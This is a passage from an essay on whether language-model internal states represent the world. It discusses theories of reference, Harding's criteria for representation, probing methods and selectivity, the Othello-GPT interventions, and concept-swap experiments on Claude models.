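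This is compatible with a model's words referring to things. An automatic station announcement that the next train goes to Paris is false if the train goes to Lille, even though the loudspeaker didn't intend anything by it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding would let us call a false output the model's own mistake, and not just words that would mislead anyone who believed them.

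### Which versions of the account give a yes?

The answer varies with the theory, and sometimes with the training:

| Version of the account | Trained only to predict text | Also trained on accuracy or results |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAwarePatterns' formula | Yes, as for any pattern | Yes |
| Kripke's chain of naming | Yes, if conforming to others' use is enough to join | The same |
| Conceptual role | Yes for "and", only partly for "Paris" | The same |
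| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Probably about text, if anything | Unclear |
| Function (Dretske, Millikan, Shea) | Mostly about text, with games a possible exception | Plausibly about the world |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert's survival test | Almost no meaning | Almost no meaning |

Fodor's theory has the same difficulty here as with the retinal image of a cow. Everything reaches the model as text, so the city of Paris can affect the model's state for Paris only through strings such as "Paris" and "the French capital". No single string is essential, but a critic can propose that the state is about any one of them.

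Kolchinsky and Wolpert would scramble the connection between the model's states and Paris to see whether the model persisted. The computer would run just as well. Its owners might replace a model that kept making mistakes about Paris, but then the model's survival would depend on the owners' standards, and the theory was meant to avoid relying on outside standards.

The two most promising approaches, Kripke's theory and theories based on function, can disagree about the same output. Suppose a model trained only on text answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If its words belong to the chain of naming, the sentence is about Sydney and is false. But if the only function of the state that produced the sentence is to track what people write, that state may have worked perfectly, because people do write that Sydney is the capital.

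## Can the account be used to test a machine's internal states?

When a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have an internal state that tracks the country's capital and is wrong, or it may say "Sydney" just because the word is common after "Australia". The answer alone doesn't show which, so researchers have to look at the model's internal states. They are better placed to do this than neuroscientists, because they can record every number inside a model, change any of them and run the same input again.

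The causal-informational account suggests three checks on whether a state is about some variable X:

- Upstream: does the state carry information about X?
- Downstream: does changing the state change behaviour as a change in X should?
- Error: can the state be wrong about X, with behaviour following the mistake?

Measures based on recordings alone, such as intersection information, can't settle the downstream check, so it needs interventions.

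### Harding's criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes criteria of this kind in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She divides a model at some layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called activations, and the later layers turn the activations into an output. On her view, a model's activations across a task represent a property of its inputs if they carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform the task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as a contribution to a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

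In one example, she imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that this is because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. We can't check this plausible suggestion until we know what it would take for BERT to represent a word as a verb, and to be wrong about it.

### Reading a state with a probe

For the upstream check, researchers usually train a probe, a small program that takes a model's activations and guesses some property of the input. A linear probe gives each possible label a score by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results:

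score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations and w₁ to wₙ are the weights for that label. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Researchers set the weights using inputs whose labels they know, then test the probe on new inputs.

A probe's errors put a lower limit on how much information the activations carry. If Z is the property, h the activations and L the probe's average error in bits, then

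I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

Suppose half the sentences in a test have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so that H(Z) is one bit. If the probe's average error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number. They may carry more, since a better probe might have a lower average error.

According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), if representing something just meant carrying information about it, language models would face no special barrier to representing the world. But a successful probe can mislead in two ways.

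A probe may have learned the task itself. Activations preserve most of what was in the input, so a powerful enough probe could work out the answer from them even if the model never did. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) suggested comparing each probe with a second one trained on random labels. For example, "dog" might always get the label 3 and "run" the label 7. The second probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. They call the difference between the two probes' accuracies selectivity. If a large probe scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on the random ones, its selectivity is only two percentage points. A simpler probe that scores 94% and 60% has a selectivity of 34 points, so it is better evidence about the model.

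Probes can give very clear results. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a count was odd or even were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

But the random labels have to rule out the shortcut a probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a model's internal state will succeed. Transplants succeed more often when the state comes from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting the state's position in the chain. All 50 probes in the paper's main results did better than probes that could use only position.

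*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe's accuracy on random labels fell sharply when the activations came from a model with random weights. How well a probe memorises labels therefore depends partly on the activations, so low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful.

A probe can also mislead by finding information that the model doesn't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, discusses evidence that a probe can detect properties irrelevant to the task the model was trained on. Before the rewiring, the greenhouse's left lamp carried unused information. A better probe can't fix this, because a probe examines only the activations, and whether the model uses the information depends on what happens after them.

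### Changing a state

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by removing it and seeing how the output changes. Harding describes a model that has to continue "the man with the children". Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two probabilities closer together, perhaps to 50% each. If the result is instead 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the intervention has changed the tense and left the information about number intact. The output therefore has to get worse in the way you would expect from losing that information, not just get worse.

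Researchers can change the information instead of removing it. If they change the state from singular to plural, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". This test is closer to the downstream check, because it compares the effect of changing the state with the effect of changing the sentence.

It is hard to change one property at a time because the same activations carry information about many. Suppose a probe for the subject's number reads h₁, and a probe for tense reads h₁ + h₂. Setting h₁ to zero removes the information about number but also disturbs the information about tense. Harding proposes monitoring probes for other properties and choosing interventions that leave their predictions roughly unchanged. This protects only the properties being monitored. If no intervention can separate two properties, she thinks it may be indeterminate which one the model represents,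 much as it may be indeterminate whether the frog represents a fly or a dark spot.

An intervention can also remove too little. In one method, researchers train a linear probe, remove everything it relies on, train another, and repeat until linear probes fail. A nonlinear probe may still succeed afterwards, so if the model's behaviour doesn't change, the model may be using the information that was left.

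Harding's error check examines the model's failures. Researchers could change BERT's state for "waltzes" from verb to noun, leave everything else the same, and see whether the model now assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If it does, the state misrepresented the word, and this helped cause the wrong answer. If it doesn't, the fault was probably somewhere else.

### Learning a board from a list of moves

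The best-known early experiment with both probes and interventions used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4". The model was trained to predict the next move, and was never given the rules or a picture of the board.

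The model's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from about 93% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes were wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the random network. So training had given the network information about the board that the probes couldn't get from a random network receiving the moves.

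For the downstream check, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the original colour from information that the change hadn't reached. Then they compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. They tested 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a real game and 1,000 that could not:

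| Altered board | Average errors without intervention | Average errors with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Could occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not occur in a game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The impossible boards suggest that the state works as a record of the squares. Since the moves determine the board, a state that carries information about the board also carries information about which lists of moves could have led to it, so a critic could propose that the state is only about the moves. But no list of legal moves leads to an impossible board, and the model still predicted the right moves for it.

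These interventions also pass a version of the error check. Each one made the state incorrect about the game the model had received, and the predicted moves matched the incorrect state. But the researchers caused these errors, and Harding's test would start with errors the model makes on its own. A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games chose illegal moves about 5% of the time, so one could look for squares that its state represented incorrectly, correct them, and see whether the model then chose legal moves.

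### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Linear probes failed on Othello-GPT because researchers had trained them to read the wrong variable, whether each disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99%.

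The exclusive-or rule from the staircase light shows why. Let a be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent. Let b be 1 if it is White's turn and 0 if it is Black's. The disc is black when exactly one of a and b is 1. A linear probe for "black" would have to give high scores to (1,0) and (0,1) and low scores to (0,0) and (1,1). But for any weighted sum, the scores for the first pair add up to the same total as the scores for the second pair, so no linear probe can do this. The information about colour was present, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't extract.

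Choosing the right variable also made the interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier method did. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about halfway through a game, the model often computed the legal moves in a layer before the one where its state for the whole board became correct. Yet changing that state late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected. They suggest that the model has more than one method for choosing moves. A state can therefore pass the downstream check without being the only thing the model relies on.

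Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the investigation with seven language models. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network, though it is stronger evidence about what information the models have than about how they use it.

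### Swapping a spider for an ant

Othello is a small world with exact rules, whereas a large language model deals with countless subjects. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied concepts inside the company's Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each token, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. The effect is averaged over a thousand different texts, so a direction reflects the model's general tendency to use a word rather than the word's role in one sentence.

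One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else the same. For example, 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would become 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

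They tried this swap on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The answer that matched the new concept came first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model used the concept to get to the answer, rather than that the "ant" direction already contained some "6".

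Another experiment shows that most of what a probe finds can have little effect on a model's answer. The researchers built probes for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each probe's direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the lens directions.

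The same information can also matter for one task and not for another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about as often in that task as in the others. The model must have had another way of keeping to the language that the swap didn't affect.

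The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. A failed swap could mean that the model doesn't use the concept or that the lens has found the wrong direction for it. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

The concept "spider" isn't true or false by itself. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes finding a concept, such as "cat", from finding a proposition, such as "the cat sat on the mat". In Othello, a probe for one square gives a proposition, because "E4 is black" can be false. In the spider experiment, we have to supply the proposition ourselves, presumably that the animal in the question is a spider. After the swap, the state would mean that the animal is an ant, and the answer "6" follows from that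 mistake.

### Three machines

We can now run the procedure on two simpler machines and compare them with the language model. The first is Armstrong's thermostat, whose sensor is sometimes in the sun. The second is the laptop's battery indicator, whose faulty meter registers only three quarters of the current. Suppose the laptop saves its work and shuts down when the stored charge reading reaches 5%. When the battery has supplied all of its 5,000 milliamp-hours, the meter has registered only 3,750, so the stored reading is still 25% and the laptop goes dead without saving anything.

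| | Thermostat | Battery indicator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | "Hot" or "cold" reading | Stored charge | Amount of "spider" in the activations |
| X | Temperature of the room | Charge in the battery | Animal the question is about |
| Upstream | Yes, but less in a sunny house than in a laboratory | Yes, if the meter works well | Yes, the lens shows the unstated animal |
| Downstream | Forcing the reading to "hot" turns the heater off | Setting the stored charge to 4% makes the laptop shut down | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes 8 legs to 6 |
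| Error | Sun on the sensor leaves a cold room unheated | The laptop goes dead at a reading of 25% | The swap produces a wrong answer, but the experimenters caused the error |

The thermostat and the battery indicator do better on the error check than the language model, because their mistakes arise in ordinary use. Correcting those mistakes also improves the behaviour. Shading the thermostat's sensor makes the heater come on, and resetting the laptop's stored charge to its true value makes the laptop shut down in time. To run the same test on the language model, researchers would need questions that it got wrong because its internal state represented the wrong animal.

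### Choosing what to test

The procedure leaves the choice of X to the investigator. In Othello, "mine or yours" turned out to be a better choice than "black or white", and the experiments could show this because a black piece switches between "mine" and "yours" whenever the turn changes. Other pairs are harder to separate. The model's "spider" state might be about spiders or about what people write about spiders. Swapping it for "ant" can't show which, because the model also learned about ants' legs from text. An investigator would need cases where what people write is false, as it sometimes is about Australia's capital.

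The investigator also chooses the test environments. In a laboratory where the sun never reaches the sensor, the thermostat's reading tracks the room's temperature and the sensor's temperature equally well. In a house where sunlight warms the sensor, the two temperatures can differ. A state might pass every check for one variable only because nobody has tested it in an environment where another variable would give a different result.

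The result also depends on which behaviour researchers test. If they had only asked the model to continue the Spanish passage, they would have concluded that the "Spanish" state did nothing. Harding accepts that her criteria apply relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful for explaining what a model does. This is a real drawback, but the Spanish experiment shows why a claim about how a model uses a state has to mention a task. Testing many tasks is a better way to get generality than leaving the task out.

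Gurnee and colleagues swapped a model's internal states associated with different countries, months, animals and numbers. When they swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the answers for China. Across 192 trials with 16 kinds of question, the expected answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and numbers worst. These results are good evidence that many parts of the model use some of the same states, but there is no obvious success rate at which a state begins to represent something. Harding thinks the evidence comes in degrees and that where we draw the line depends on what we want to explain.

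### Does the procedure admit too much?

The upstream check alone would admit almost anything. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) observes that a rock conveys information just as a thermometer or a watch does. The downstream check excludes most rocks. It also excludes the pine's rings if we consider only the tree, because sanding down the ring of 1580 wouldn't make the pine behave as if that year had been wet.

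A row of dominoes is a harder case. Whether the middle domino has fallen carries information about whether someone pushed the first, and knocking over the middle one makes the last one fall, just as pushing the first would. If a cat knocks over the middle domino, the last one falls even though nobody pushed the first. The middle domino then seems to have misrepresented whether the first was pushed, and the last one seems to have fallen because of that error.

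One can reply that it isn't a mistake for the last domino to fall when no one has pushed the first, because it isn't supposed to fall only when someone does. Harding's criteria include a standard for what is supposed to happen, since a task comes with a measure of how good each output is, and correcting a state has to improve the output. But she lets the investigator choose the task. If we attach a bell to the last domino and decide that it should ring only when someone pushes the first, the dominoes meet her criteria.

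Harding stipulates the task because she wants a test that researchers can use without first solving the grounding problem. This is sensible for many purposes, since an engineer who wants to know why BERT misjudged a sentence already knows what counts as a good answer. But someone who wants to know whether a machine's states have content of their own can't get the standard of success from an investigator. The standard would have to come from something like the machine's training, and the procedure would then depend on a theory of function that it can't test. *Representation in large language models* avoids the problem by leaving out Harding's requirement about error, but without a requirement like that it is hard to say why the dominoes don't represent the push.

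### Would passing show understanding or consciousness?

A thermostat can pass all three checks, but nobody would conclude that it understands temperature. Its reading only turns a heater on and off. The swap of France for China is more impressive because one change affected answers about a capital, a language and a continent. If understanding France includes being able to use knowledge about it in many ways, these tests are relevant to understanding, and a model could do better or worse on them. But they wouldn't answer Searle's objection, however many swaps succeeded.

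Passing the test is even weaker evidence about consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues compare the states they found to a global workspace. In this idea from neuroscience, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face's article on the study concludes that the study doesn't show whether it does.

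In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness and suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each point in the text. Sonnet 4.5 and two larger models still wrote fluently, but used much less of the language of experience and sounded more mechanical. The same thing happened when the researchers asked for a description of someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. The suppressed states evidently help the models write about experience, whether it is attributed to the models or to someone else.
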